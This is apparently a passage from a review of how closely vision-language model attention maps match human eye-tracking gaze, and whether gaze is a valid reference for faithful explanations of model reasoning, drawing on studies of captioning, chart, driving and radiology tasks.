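Most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning in general. VGPO's average is 2.8 points higher than DAPO's in mathematics and 3.7 points higher on the image-dependent benchmarks. About two-thirds of the image-dependent gain comes from one object-counting test, where the score rises from 85.5% to 95.5%.

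Wang and colleagues also report stronger visual activation after training. This is weaker evidence that the image supports the text than the same pattern would be in a model without that training, because the training used a closely related score to adjust the model. A token's state may resemble the image because the model has just used the image there, or because the word is "triangle" and the image contains one. Training could raise the score by making the model produce more words that name things in the image. The same weakness applies to the models that Esmaeilkhani and Latecki fine-tuned, since they were trained directly to attend to the line crossings.

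Interventions can directly test whether VGPO makes late reasoning depend on the image. If it does, removing the image at token 200 should hurt the VGPO model more than one trained with DAPO, on replies of similar length. The VGPO model should also recover more often when someone swaps the picture. Zhu and colleagues ran a comparable check on their trained grounder by masking the regions it attended to, and accuracy fell by 47.3 points. That drop is much stronger evidence of dependence than any attention map that the training helped to shape.

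## How closely does model attention match where people look?

An eye tracker can record where people look while they describe a picture. If a model describes the same picture, researchers can compare its attention map with a map of the people's gaze.

### From fixations to a score

Between quick movements, the eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second, a pause called a fixation. To make a fixation map, researchers mark every fixation on the picture, usually give longer ones more weight, and blur the marks into a heatmap. They then enlarge the model's coarser attention map to the same size and correlate the two maps pixel by pixel.

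Many studies use Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which depends only on the order of the values. The table shows an invented example in which two people and two models divide their attention among five regions of a picture.

| | Dog | Boy | Ball | Sofa | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's looking time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Ben's looking time | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
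| Flat attention map | 0.204 | 0.202 | 0.198 | 0.200 | 0.196 |
| Sharp attention map | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The flat map has a ρ of 0.9 with each person, although it barely distinguishes the dog from the wall. The sharp map scores 0.3 with Ann and 0.2 with Ben. Other measures also use the size of the values. Histogram intersection takes the smaller of the model's and the person's values in each region and adds these up. It gives the two maps almost the same score against Ann (0.66 and 0.63). Normalized scanpath saliency rescales the attention map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages it over the points where people looked, so a chance-level match scores 0.

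People do not look at exactly the same places, so researchers also measure how well one person's fixation map predicts another's. This score is the human upper bound, and a model's score is easier to interpret as a share of it. Ann and Ben's maps have a ρ of 0.8, so a model that scored 0.4 would reach half the bound.

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, report a score of 0.243 for one model, where the human upper bound is 0.272. They convert both numbers with Fisher's z-transformation, which makes correlations more suitable for averaging, before dividing:

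z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

0.248 / 0.279 = 0.89

The model therefore reaches about 89% of the bound. For correlations this small, dividing them directly gives nearly the same answer.

"Upper bound" is a slightly misleading name, because a map can exceed it. The flat map's 0.9 is higher than the 0.8 between Ann and Ben because its ranking lies between theirs. If each participant's map were a shared pattern plus unrelated personal variation, a perfect copy of the shared pattern would correlate with each map at √0.272, or about 0.52, which is nearly twice the bound. A score of 89% means that the model predicts one person's gaze almost as well as another person's gaze does, not that it captures 89% of what is predictable.

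### Four captioning models

Christian and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 49 people as they looked at 200 photographs, each with at least one person in it. In the Describe task, 22 participants described the scene. In the Social task, the other 27 chose someone in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to.

The researchers trained four small captioning models on the same data, one for each pairing of two encoders with two decoders. One encoder was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which builds features from neighbouring pixels, and the other was a vision transformer (ViT), which uses attention between image patches. The LSTM decoder carries a memory from word to word and computes one attention map per word, much like the captioning model in *Show, Attend and Tell*. The Transformer decoder has 32 heads, so it computes 32 maps per word.

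For each Transformer model and task, the researchers used the single head that best matched human gaze. They split the photographs into five groups, picked the best head on four groups and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every group. The same head was best all five times, so luck on particular photographs does not explain its score. Choosing the best head also gives the Transformers an advantage, since the LSTMs have only one attention map.

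| | Social, share of bound | Describe, share of bound | Patches attended | Similarity between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 88.8% | 89.0% | about 195 | 0.745 |
| ViT and LSTM | 81.3% | 82.5% | about 195 | 0.767 |
| CNN and Transformer | 73.8% | 60.3% | 91–118 | 0.344 |
| ViT and Transformer | 56.6% | 46.8% | 121–148 | 0.349 |
| People | 100% | 100% | 18 and 26 | 0.658 |

The LSTM models matched human gaze better than the Transformer models in both tasks, and did so on five other measures. The choice of decoder explained 43% of the variance in the scores, and the choice of encoder explained 9%. The Transformer decoders were larger and deeper, so size and depth may account for part of the difference.

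The "patches attended" column converts the entropy of each map into the number of equally weighted patches that would have the same entropy. The values for the LSTM maps are close to 196, the total number of patches in each photograph, so these maps are almost uniform. Like the flat map in the invented example, they rank the patches in roughly the same order as people's gaze but are less sharp.

Flat maps may have an advantage because people explore a new picture before they describe it, leaving fixations in many places. Christian and colleagues tested the effect of smoothness by blurring every map by the amount that suited it best. All the scores rose and the ranking stayed the same. With the CNN encoder, the LSTM's lead in the Social task fell from 15 points to 7, but it did not shrink with the ViT encoder. Smoothness therefore explains some, but not most, of the difference between decoders.

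The last column shows how similar each model's maps were across the two tasks. The LSTM maps changed less than human gaze did, and the researchers count the Transformers' larger change as a human-like feature. But the Transformer maps changed far more than human gaze did, with similarity scores of 0.34 and 0.35, about 0.31 below the human score. The LSTMs' scores are only about 0.1 above it. Each model also had further training on Social captions before it did that task, so this compares two versions of a model and does not show one model adapting to a new instruction.

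These results provide little evidence about where a model attends for individual words. The researchers averaged each model's attention over the whole caption, so a map can match human gaze well even if the model attends to the dog when generating "grass" and to the grass when generating "dog".

They also used the maps to predict brain activity in eight people who had viewed other photographs in a scanner. The encoder affected how well the maps predicted this activity, but the decoder had no overall effect. These people kept their eyes on the centre of the picture, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of the gaze experiment, but maps that match gaze more closely evidently don't necessarily predict brain activity better.

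### Looking at the middle, and at people

People tend to look at the centre of a picture, regardless of what it shows. To test how much this could explain the scores, Christian and colleagues made a centre map for each photograph by averaging all fixations on the other 199. They also scored two large open-weight VLMs, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B, and annotators' outlines of the people in each photograph.

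They used partial correlation to remove the effect of the centre. This measures how well a model's map matches the fixations beyond what the centre map predicts. They recalculated the human upper bound in the same way.

| Share of the human upper bound | Social | Social, centre removed | Describe | Describe, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre map | 74% | −2% | 94% | −3% |
| Outlines of people | 98% | 92% | 80% | 72% |
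| CNN and LSTM | 89% | 68% | 89% | 54% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 54% | 66% | 32% |

In the Describe task, a map that doesn't depend on the photograph matches human gaze better than all four captioning models. In the Social task, so does a map that highlights every person. Reaching 89% of the human upper bound is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The models' attention does carry some information about each photograph, because all four still matched human gaze after the correction. The LSTMs also still matched it better than the Transformers, though the difference was no longer statistically significant in one of the four comparisons.

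Molmo's score falls the least, and after the correction it is the closest of the six models to human gaze. Molmo is also a transformer, so the poor scores of the small Transformer decoders don't show that transformers in general match gaze badly. Of the two large VLMs, only Molmo is comparable to the best captioning model, although the study's main text describes both that way.

The large VLMs' scores also come from a single attention head per task. The researchers chose each head, out of 784 in Molmo and 128 in Qwen3.5, for its match with human gaze. Like the localization heads of Kang and colleagues, these heads don't show how the model's other heads behave.

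### Film clips and upcoming words

In *Attention, not scale, drives human-AI alignment in multimodal language prediction*, Kewenig, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) compared model attention with human gaze over time. They took 100 six-second clips from two films and ended each clip just before a particular word of dialogue. Of 600 participants, 200 watched the clips with sound, 200 watched without sound, and 200 only listened. Participants rated how relevant each clip was for predicting the word, and webcams recorded the gaze of the two groups that watched.

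The researchers divided each clip into fifteen 400-millisecond segments and correlated human gaze with model attention in each one. They used BLIP and CLIP, which both predate today's VLMs. BLIP writes captions and has separate cross-attention from text to image, while CLIP only scores how well an image and a text match. For the clips with sound, the average correlation with human gaze was 0.27 for BLIP's cross-attention in its best layer and 0.233 for CLIP's attention. The human upper bound was 0.32.

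Kewenig and colleagues say the BLIP result explains 70% of the variance between participants. That figure appears to be the square of the ratio, since (0.27 / 0.32)² is 0.71. Christian and colleagues use the unsquared ratio, which would be about 84% for BLIP. It would still be wrong to rank BLIP just below their best captioning model, because the two studies used different pictures, eye trackers and smoothing.

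A shared preference for the centre explains only part of the match. Kewenig and colleagues also calculated information gain, which compares the probability that two maps give to the places where people looked. BLIP's cross-attention gained 0.89 bits over a centre-bias map, so it gave those places a typical probability about 1.9 times as high (2^0.89).

The summary also claims that cross-attention "reliably tracked anticipatory human fixations". Anticipation would mean that people looked at something because they expected to hear its name. But participants saw the target word before each clip began, so they may instead have been searching for the thing it named. The study also compared gaze and attention within the same 400-millisecond segments and did not test whether one came before the other. The data show that BLIP's attention and people's gaze often fell on the same places at about the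 same time, but not that either anticipated the word.

An experiment by Altmann and Kamide is a better test of anticipation. Listeners look at a scene with a boy, a cake and several toys while they hear "The boy will eat the cake". After "eat", they tend to look at the cake before they hear its name. They do this less after "move", which could apply to any of the objects.

In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) gave four CLIP models the 18 original scenes and their sentences. They used attributions, which divide CLIP's score for how well the sentence matches the picture into contributions from each pair of a word and an image patch. They chose these over attention weights, citing Jain and Wallace's doubts about attention weights. They added up the contributions of the words so far, then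 took the target object's share minus the average for the other objects.

Averaged over the four models, this preference for the target was 0.267 higher at "eat the" than at "move the". The difference at "cake" was 0.033 and not statistically significant. This resembles the pattern in human gaze, but the researchers collected no new gaze data and did not correlate the models' results with the original recordings. They left out a fifth model because its attributions to the target were already negative when the verb began.

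CLIP may simply associate "eat" with cakes. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the original experiment can't rule it out for people either. The timing is also a problem, because the researchers encoded each full sentence once instead of adding one word at a time. A mask stops "eat" from drawing on "cake", but how much "eat" contributes to the match between the whole sentence and the picture can still depend on later words. Running CLIP on just "The boy will eat the" would test anticipation more cleanly.

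### Asking a model where it would look

Another approach is to ask the model to name the places it would look at. This works even with closed models, but the answer is generated text, not a record of the model's attention. A model could list sensible places without having attended to them in that order, or much at all.

Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected both the points that models stated and their attention weights for the same photographs. Two open-weight VLMs, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B, received 4,887 photographs with two instructions. One told them to search for an object, such as a bottle, and the other to study the photograph for a memory test. Zhang asked for 20 answers, given as coordinates, per photograph and instruction, and turned the first five points of each answer into a map. For comparison, he pooled fixations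 from two existing datasets in which groups of ten people had done similar tasks with the same photographs.

Zhang made the attention maps from the model's attention weights as it read the prompt, using those from the word for the object or, in the memory instruction, from "remember". He subtracted the attention that came from the rest of the prompt and removed two corners that acted as sinks. He had chosen the layers that best matched human fixations on 54 other photographs. The table shows the average Pearson correlation, which uses the actual values rather than their order, when the model and the people had the same task.

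| | Qwen, stated points | Qwen, attention | Gemma, stated points | Gemma, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, object present | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Search, object absent | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Memory test | 0.48 | 0.41–0.42 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.13 |

The stated points matched human fixations better than attention did in every case, and the gap was widest for Gemma in the memory test. Part of the gap may come from the method, since the stated points combine 20 answers and the attention map comes from a single run. Using different heads or tokens might also have produced better attention maps.

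The high scores with the object present are the least surprising, because people look at the object and the prompt told the models to point to it. When it was absent, the models had to infer where it might be, such as near the plates on a buffet table. With the object absent, Qwen's search points correlated more strongly with the fixations of people who were searching (0.45) than with those of people studying the same photographs (0.19). Attention in both models also matched the searchers better, but by a smaller margin.

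These correlations are much higher than the 0.243 from Christian and colleagues, but the match may not be closer. Zhang compared each model with the pooled fixations of ten people, while Christian and colleagues compared theirs with one person at a time. Pooling raises correlations by removing much of the variation between people. Zhang does not report a human upper bound, but does cite a model trained on human fixations from these datasets. That model scored 0.68 for search with the object present, 0.54 with it absent and 0.59 for the memory test. The stated points beat it only when the object was present.

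In the search task, the models' agreement with people on where to look did not extend to the order of looking. For photographs without the object, Zhang compared the sequence of each model's five points with the sequence of each person's first five fixations, then subtracted the score for the same points in random order. The difference was close to zero for both models in the search task and higher in the memory task.

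Zhang's explanation is that the models do not search step by step. Qwen often concluded that the object was absent and then listed places where it might have been. The prompt may also have contributed. It asked for locations from most to least likely, whereas people start at the centre of the screen and may check a nearby place before a more likely one further away.

### The seconds before an accident

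Timing matters more when the scene is changing. In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) studied how people and VLMs predict traffic accidents. They cut 100 driving videos, half of which ended in an accident, into five overlapping two-second clips each. Thirty licensed drivers watched the clips in random order and predicted whether an accident was about to happen, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Five VLMs made the same predictions.

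The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed accidents and false alarms, for the drivers and two of the models.

| Seconds before the event | 6.5–4.5 | 5.5–3.5 | 4.5–2.5 | 3.5–1.5 | 2.5–0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| InternVL-3 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

The drivers did worse than Gemini on the earliest clips but better on the third, whose midpoint is 3.5 seconds before the event. Ryu and Wallraven say that people shift their attention at this point and the models fail to.

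The evidence for a gap in prediction is strong, but the evidence about attention is weaker. In the accident videos, the correlation between different drivers' gaze maps rose from 0.71 in the third clip to 0.74 in the fourth, while the safe videos showed no significant change over time. This correlation measures how much the drivers agreed on where to look, which can change without their attention shifting to something new. The drivers also saw the clips separately and in random order, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone's attention moved as an accident unfolded.

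Ryu and Wallraven used gradient-based attributions for the models instead of attention weights. They ranked seven kinds of region, such as vehicles, people and sky, by how much attribution or gaze each received relative to its size, then compared the rankings. InternVL-3's rankings matched people's less closely than people's rankings matched one another, and the gap was the same in all five periods. If people's gaze had shifted 3.5 seconds before the event and the model's attributions had not, the gap should have widened around then.

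Four example clips fit the researchers' account better. InternVL-3's ranking was close to the human ranking when people's priorities stayed the same, but less close when those priorities changed, for example when drivers looked at an overpass or an overhead sign. However, the researchers chose these clips by how well the model matched people, so the clips illustrate the account but don't test it.

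Model attention that matched human gaze more closely was not usually associated with better predictions. Ryu and Wallraven compared videos that the models predicted well with those they predicted badly, separating accident videos from safe ones and testing three kinds of prompting. The match with human gaze differed significantly in only one of the six comparisons, for safe videos when the prompt told the model what to attend to.

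## Is human gaze a valid reference for a model's reasoning?

A high score for gaze agreement means that a model's map resembles a map of where people looked. The evidence a question calls for can differ from the evidence a particular model used, and gaze is a much better guide to the first. Some researchers nevertheless treat the human map as the correct one. *ChartGaze* (Salamatian, Abaskohi et al., 2025), for example, calls its recorded eye movements the "ground-truth" for attention to charts.

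### The case for gaze

Where people look depends on what they want to know. In an example from *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016), people chose to look at the floor when asked about the type of surface, and at the player and racket when asked about the game. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found people look at what the current step of a task requires, often just before they need it. To compare two lines on a chart, someone may look from the legend to one line, along it to the relevant point and across to the axis, then do the same for the other line. An object box around the lines would leave out the legend, the axis and the order in which the person used them.

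Comparing a model's attention with human gaze could also expose shortcuts. Suppose a chart is titled "Exports fall after 2015 peak", and a user asks when exports peaked. People who read the chart look at the top of the curve and then down at the axis. If the model's attention is on the title, the model may have copied the year without reading the curve, and it could fail on a chart with a title that doesn't give the year.

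### The case against it

Some human fixations reflect limits of eyesight and memory that a VLM does not share. People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, so they have to move their eyes to read a chart, while a VLM receives all the image patches at once. People also look back at things instead of remembering them. Sarch and colleagues let their participants mark objects they had already counted, to reduce the load on memory.

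People can also use parts of an image they are not looking at directly. Someone can judge which of two neighbouring bars is taller while looking at the gap between them, and the fixation map will highlight the gap.

A fixation doesn't show how the person used what they saw. They may have found the target, rejected a similar object or checked an earlier conclusion. *Gaze-to-text Generation* (2026) describes a system that uses eye movements to infer what a person is looking for. In one example, the person was looking for a black car on the right. The full system identified the correct car, but a version that had not learned from people thinking aloud identified a red car as the target.

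Experts differ from one another too. *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared five radiologists who each read the same 41 chest X-rays. The correlation between their gaze paths averaged 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. If two radiologists reach the same diagnosis by different paths, neither path is the only correct one for a model to follow.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

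The most basic objection is that gaze is a human standard, and a faithful explanation has to match the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that it is dangerous to mistake a merely plausible explanation for a faithful one. For example, a judge might see a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may act on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

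Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should use neither human ratings of explanations nor human labels. People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because they would already have to understand the model. Human labels reflect what the model should have done, but an explanation has to work for wrong answers too. If a model reads the wrong line on a chart, an accurate attention map should highlight that line. That map would score poorly against the gaze of people who read the right line, because it shows what the model actually read.

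The same problem can occur when the answer is right. Suppose the model in the exports example did copy the year from the title, and two explanation methods produce different maps of its answer.

| | Agreement with gaze | Does covering the highlighted area change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Map that highlights the title | Low | Yes |
| Map that highlights the peak of the curve | High | No |

The map that hides the model's shortcut matches human gaze better than the map that reveals it. Gaze can help expose the shortcut only if the researcher already has the second map and some reason to trust it. When a map differs from gaze, either the model used different evidence from people or the map is wrong, and gaze data cannot show which.

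Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that many tests of faithfulness assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Treating human gaze as ground truth extends this assumption to people, because it supposes that a model that gives the same answers as people should also use the same evidence. A VLM that reads the title is a counterexample, since it gives the same answer as people but uses different evidence.

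A system can produce human-like gaze maps without using them to answer a question. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) prompted models such as GPT-4o to predict where people would look, and the predictions broadly matched human gaze.

Plausible explanations may still tend to be more faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between the two in explanations written by language models, with GPT-4o judging plausibility. The sample was small, and the paper urges caution. Even a strong correlation across models would not show that a particular explanation was faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) objects to plausibility as a goal. It treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation,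 and calls pursuing it in AI an ethical issue.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be perfectly faithful. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. For heatmaps, they describe a test called erasure, which works like the deletion tests for attention maps.

### Early comparisons with human attention

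Instead of using an eye tracker, Das and colleagues showed about 800 online workers blurred photographs with questions and had them rub with the mouse to sharpen the parts needed for the answer. In a pilot, they tried three versions of the task and had other people answer the questions from the partly sharpened pictures.

| What the first group saw | Correct answers from the second group |
|---|---|
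| Blurred picture | 75.2% |
| Blurred picture and the answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred picture, original picture and the answer | 71.2% |
| (Second group saw the full original) | 80.0% |

Das and colleagues used the version with the answer shown. The sharpened regions contained nearly everything people needed to answer the question, so these maps are more likely than most gaze recordings to mark sufficient evidence. But the workers already knew the answer and were selecting evidence for someone else, so the maps do not record how anyone found the answer. Das and colleagues also point out that a sufficient region can include parts that nobody needs.

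Das and colleagues then compared the maps with attention in two models that answered questions about images, both older than today's VLMs. The rank correlations were between 0.25 and 0.26, far below the 0.62 between people's maps. A model that predicts where people look when they have no task scored 0.50, largely because both its maps and the human ones favoured the centre of the image. When they kept only the human maps with no positive correlation with the centre, that model's correlation fell to −0.06 and the best question-answering model's to 0.11.

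Once the centre-weighted human maps were removed, attention that depended on the question did better than the task-free maps. They call this promising, but the filter made it likely. The task-free maps correlated with the centre at 0.88, so they were bound to do badly on the maps that remained. The best question-answering model also lost more than half of its own agreement with the human maps.

A year later, *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (2017) trained a separate network to predict the human maps. The predicted maps had a correlation of 0.668 with the human ones, higher than the agreement between people. Training can evidently make a network's maps resemble human ones, whether or not those maps reflect how a model answers.

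In *VQA-MHUG*, Sood and colleagues (2021) used a high-speed eye tracker to record 49 people as they read questions and looked at the pictures. They compared the recordings with the attention of five question-answering models. In every model, closer agreement with human attention to the question's words predicted better performance. This result concerns text, so it doesn't support using gaze on images as a reference.

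Even if gaze agreement were linked to accuracy, that would not show that a model's attention faithfully reflects its reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with better-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, even though no heatmap reflected how the system reached its answer.

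### Training attention to match gaze

Some researchers have used gaze to train models. ChartGaze contains 4,638 gaze maps from 32 students who answered yes/no questions about charts. Salamatian and colleagues fine-tuned four VLMs on the questions, with and without a penalty for attention that differed from the gaze map. At each pixel, the penalty is

(G − A)² / (1.1 − G)

where G is the human gaze value and A is the model's attention, averaged over heads, text tokens and a set of early layers. The same error counts 11 times as much where G is 1 as where it is 0.

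| | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, gaze training | Correlation with gaze, ordinary | Correlation with gaze, gaze training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA-450M | 62.58% | 63.77% | −0.05 | 0.39 |
| InternVL2-4B | 63.91% | 65.45% | −0.03 | 0.40 |
| InternVL2-8B | 65.36% | 67.92% | −0.02 | 0.42 |
| ChartGemma-3B | 72.49% | 72.67% | 0.09 | 0.44 |

InternVL2-8B gained the most, at 2.56 points. ChartGemma's gain of 0.18 points was not statistically significant, although its attention came to resemble gaze as closely as the other models' attention did. ChartGemma had also been the most accurate model when its attention hardly resembled gaze.

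One of Salamatian and colleagues' tests contradicts their report that better agreement with gaze consistently goes with better accuracy. When they blurred the gaze maps more widely before training TinyLLaVA, the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.49, but accuracy fell to 61.49%, lower than with no gaze at all. They attribute this to the model learning to attend to large areas, which improves the match but doesn't help it find the relevant part of the chart.

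They also tested InternVL2-8B with parts of each chart covered.

| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Gaze training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing covered | 65.36% | 67.92% |
| Areas people looked at covered | 60.14% | 59.92% |
| Other areas covered | 62.85% | 63.72% |

Covering the areas people looked at caused a loss of 5.2 points without gaze training and 8.0 points with it. Salamatian and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses these areas when it reasons. However, the loss from covering other areas also rose, from 2.5 to 4.2 points, so the model became more sensitive to covering in general. The blurring results support their claim better, because the loss from blurring the areas people looked at rose from 4.3 to 7.1 points, while the loss from blurring elsewhere stayed at about one point.

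The column for ordinary training is at least as informative. That model already lost twice as much accuracy when the researchers covered the areas people looked at, yet its attention map had no correlation with gaze. Gaze therefore identified useful evidence that the model depended on, which the attention map did not show. But the model was still 60% accurate with those areas covered. If "yes" and "no" were about equally common, as the researchers intended for most of the questions, it kept about two-thirds of its lead over guessing.

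### Why a training gain does not validate an explanation

A gaze map gives the model extra information about where the answer is in each training picture. This can improve accuracy even if the model uses the evidence in a way that no person would. The gains in InternVL2-8B were larger with less training data (3.86 points with a quarter of the dataset), as one would expect if gaze mainly supplies information that the model could otherwise learn from more examples. The information also doesn't have to come from people's gaze, since Esmaeilkhani and Latecki gained about seven points by training attention towards the places where lines crossed.

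In first-person video, the wearer's gaze can help identify their next action, because people often look at an object before they reach for it. *Gaze-VLM* (Pani and Yang, 2025) trained models to predict what someone wearing a camera would do in the next two seconds, using the wearer's gaze to guide attention during training. The models' scores, which measure similarity in meaning to a reference description, improved by up to 11% for future actions and about 7% for current ones. Gaze is therefore useful for training, but it is evidence about the wearer, not about how the model makes its prediction.

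Gaze training also spoils gaze agreement as a test, since a close match then mainly shows that the training worked.

### Scoring accuracy and gaze separately

Sarch and colleagues separated accuracy from gaze agreement in a larger experiment. They recorded eye movements in 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects or searched for something in a picture. A large VLM then wrote a chain of reasoning for each trial, with an image location at every step. Qwen3-VL-8B learned to imitate these chains, then underwent reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and the required format but did not use gaze.

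Depending on the version, the large VLM explained every fixation, chose a subset, or treated the fixations as suggestions and could add other locations. In a control, it wrote the chains without gaze data. To measure gaze agreement, the researchers turned the locations in each chain into a map and calculated its information gain over a uniform map at the points where people looked, in bits per fixation.

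| Training chains | Accuracy after imitation | Gaze agreement | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Gaze agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Fixations as suggestions | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |
| Subset of fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Every fixation, from the wrong trial | 55.8% | 0.01 | – | – |

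The original model scored 55.5% and 0.46 bits. One group of people predicted another group's fixations with 1.97 bits.

The closest imitation of gaze gave nearly the worst accuracy. Models trained to explain every fixation often re-examined the same places and got stuck in loops. This is good evidence for the objection that human eye movements reflect limits a VLM doesn't have. Giving the large VLM fixations from the wrong trial removed almost all the gaze agreement but barely changed accuracy, so with this way of using gaze, accuracy hardly depended on whether the fixations belonged to the picture.

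Using fixations as suggestions worked better, but after reinforcement learning it was no more accurate than using chains that the large VLM had written without gaze. Both reached 68.8%, with gaze agreement of 1.15 bits with fixations and 0.99 bits without, so equally accurate models can differ in how human-like they are. Before reinforcement learning, both beat a version trained on chains that another method had found by tree search. That version scored 58.4% on accuracy and 0.53 bits on gaze agreement.

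Some of the results support using gaze as a reference. Reinforcement learning raised gaze agreement in the no-gaze model from 0.71 to 0.99 bits, although nothing in the reward referred to people. Learning to answer correctly apparently led the model to point at more of the places people look at, which suggests that those places contain useful evidence. Gaze guidance also made the reasoning easier to check. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the stated location to be on or near the right target in 84.1% of steps from the gaze-guided model and 79.8% of steps from the no-gaze model. Human raters agreed with these judgements 87% to 90% of the time on a sample of 100.

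The model wrote these locations down, but its answer may not have depended on them. The gaze score also does not measure the model's internal attention.

### Learning from radiologists

Expert gaze is easier to justify as a reference, because radiologists learn a routine that reduces the risk of missing something. Lee and colleagues trained a model, GazeX, on the eye movements of five radiologists. It reports findings on a chest X-ray and the regions it associates with them, in an order meant to follow a radiologist's inspection.

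On X-rays with recorded gaze, the centres of GazeX's regions correlated with those of the radiologists' regions at about 0.63, both horizontally and vertically. Qwen2-VL, which the researchers had fine-tuned on boxes drawn from the same kind of gaze data, scored 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically. In similarity tests on smoothed maps, GazeX scored 0.89 with two of the radiologists, while the radiologists averaged over 0.90 with one another. Smoothing makes high scores easier to reach because it replaces each detailed gaze record with a broad patch.

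Removing any of the three components that teach GazeX to inspect images like a radiologist made its findings less accurate. This suggests that the training helps, but not that GazeX reached a finding through the sequence it displays. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that learns to write explanations from ones people have written. Its explanations are likely to be plausible, but the training doesn't guarantee that they are faithful to how the system reached its answer. Much the same applies to a model that learns to reproduce radiologists' inspection paths. To test whether a finding depends on the region attached to it, a researcher could cover that region and check whether the finding disappears from the report.

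The regions may be useful even if they are not faithful. A radiologist can look at the marked part of the X-ray to check whether the finding is there, though this doesn't check the model's reasoning. Lee and colleagues have not yet measured whether this reduces missed findings or saves time, and leave that to future studies with radiologists.

### Removing objects for people and models

A comparison on more equal terms would test people and models in the same way. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Perception*, did this with a method called Counterfactual Semantic Saliency. They used an image generator to remove one object at a time from a photograph, collected descriptions of both versions, and measured how much the meaning changed. The score for object o is

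CSS(o) = 1 − average similarity between descriptions with o and descriptions without o

A language model turns each description into a vector, and the similarity between two descriptions is the cosine between their vectors. If removing the dog from a picture gives an average similarity of 0.60 and removing the ball gives 0.90, the dog scores 0.40 and the ball 0.10. Even two descriptions of the same picture differ in wording, so an irrelevant object would score above zero. The ranking of objects within a picture is therefore more informative than any single score.

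The study used 307 photographs and 1,306 altered versions. The 227 human participants wrote 16,289 usable descriptions, and no one saw two versions of the same scene. Nineteen VLMs described the same pictures. The method needs only the text that models write, so it also works for closed models.

For each scene, the researchers used one group of people's descriptions to find the object that mattered most. Other people's descriptions identified the same object in 73% of scenes, and the models' descriptions did so in 57% to 65%. Guessing would succeed about 25% of the time, so the models shared much, but not all, of the human ranking. Agreement across the full rankings (Kendall's τ) was 0.58 between people and 0.37 to 0.51 between models and people.

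The models' descriptions depended more than people's descriptions did on large, central or visually striking objects, and less on people in the scene. Models with a stronger bias toward large objects tended to agree less with people about the most important object (a correlation of −0.61 across the models). Of the four biases, only this one was correlated with agreement clearly more than chance would predict (p = 0.02). Because four biases were tested, this evidence is only suggestive.

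One scene contained a fishing rod and a white bird. Without the rod, people described a pile of rubbish instead of fishing equipment. All 19 models failed to identify the object that mattered most to people. Wen and colleagues found that models could often infer a missing object from its surroundings, and sometimes described it as if it were still there. A low score therefore shows only that a model could produce its description without seeing the rod. The model may still have used the rod when it was visible.

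They also compared these scores with attention in Qwen3-VL-4B, scoring each object by the highest attention any of its pixels received at any word. The average τ was −0.34, so objects with more attention tended to matter less to the description. Taking the maximum lets a single attention sink determine an object's attention score. But sinks in random places would probably bring the correlation close to zero, and the paper does not explain why it was negative.

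The method measures only how much a whole description depends on a whole object. It left out backgrounds and anything that covered more than 30% of the picture, and it can't show when a model used an object or through which heads. But removing an object directly tests whether the description depended on it. The main problem with gaze is that it does not establish this, even for people, who may look at a bird because it is bright and moving and then write about fishing.

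### What each reference can validate

A model's written reasoning could also serve as a reference, but it too can be plausible without being faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Interventions can also disagree, as when steering and blocking the same heads gave conflicting results.

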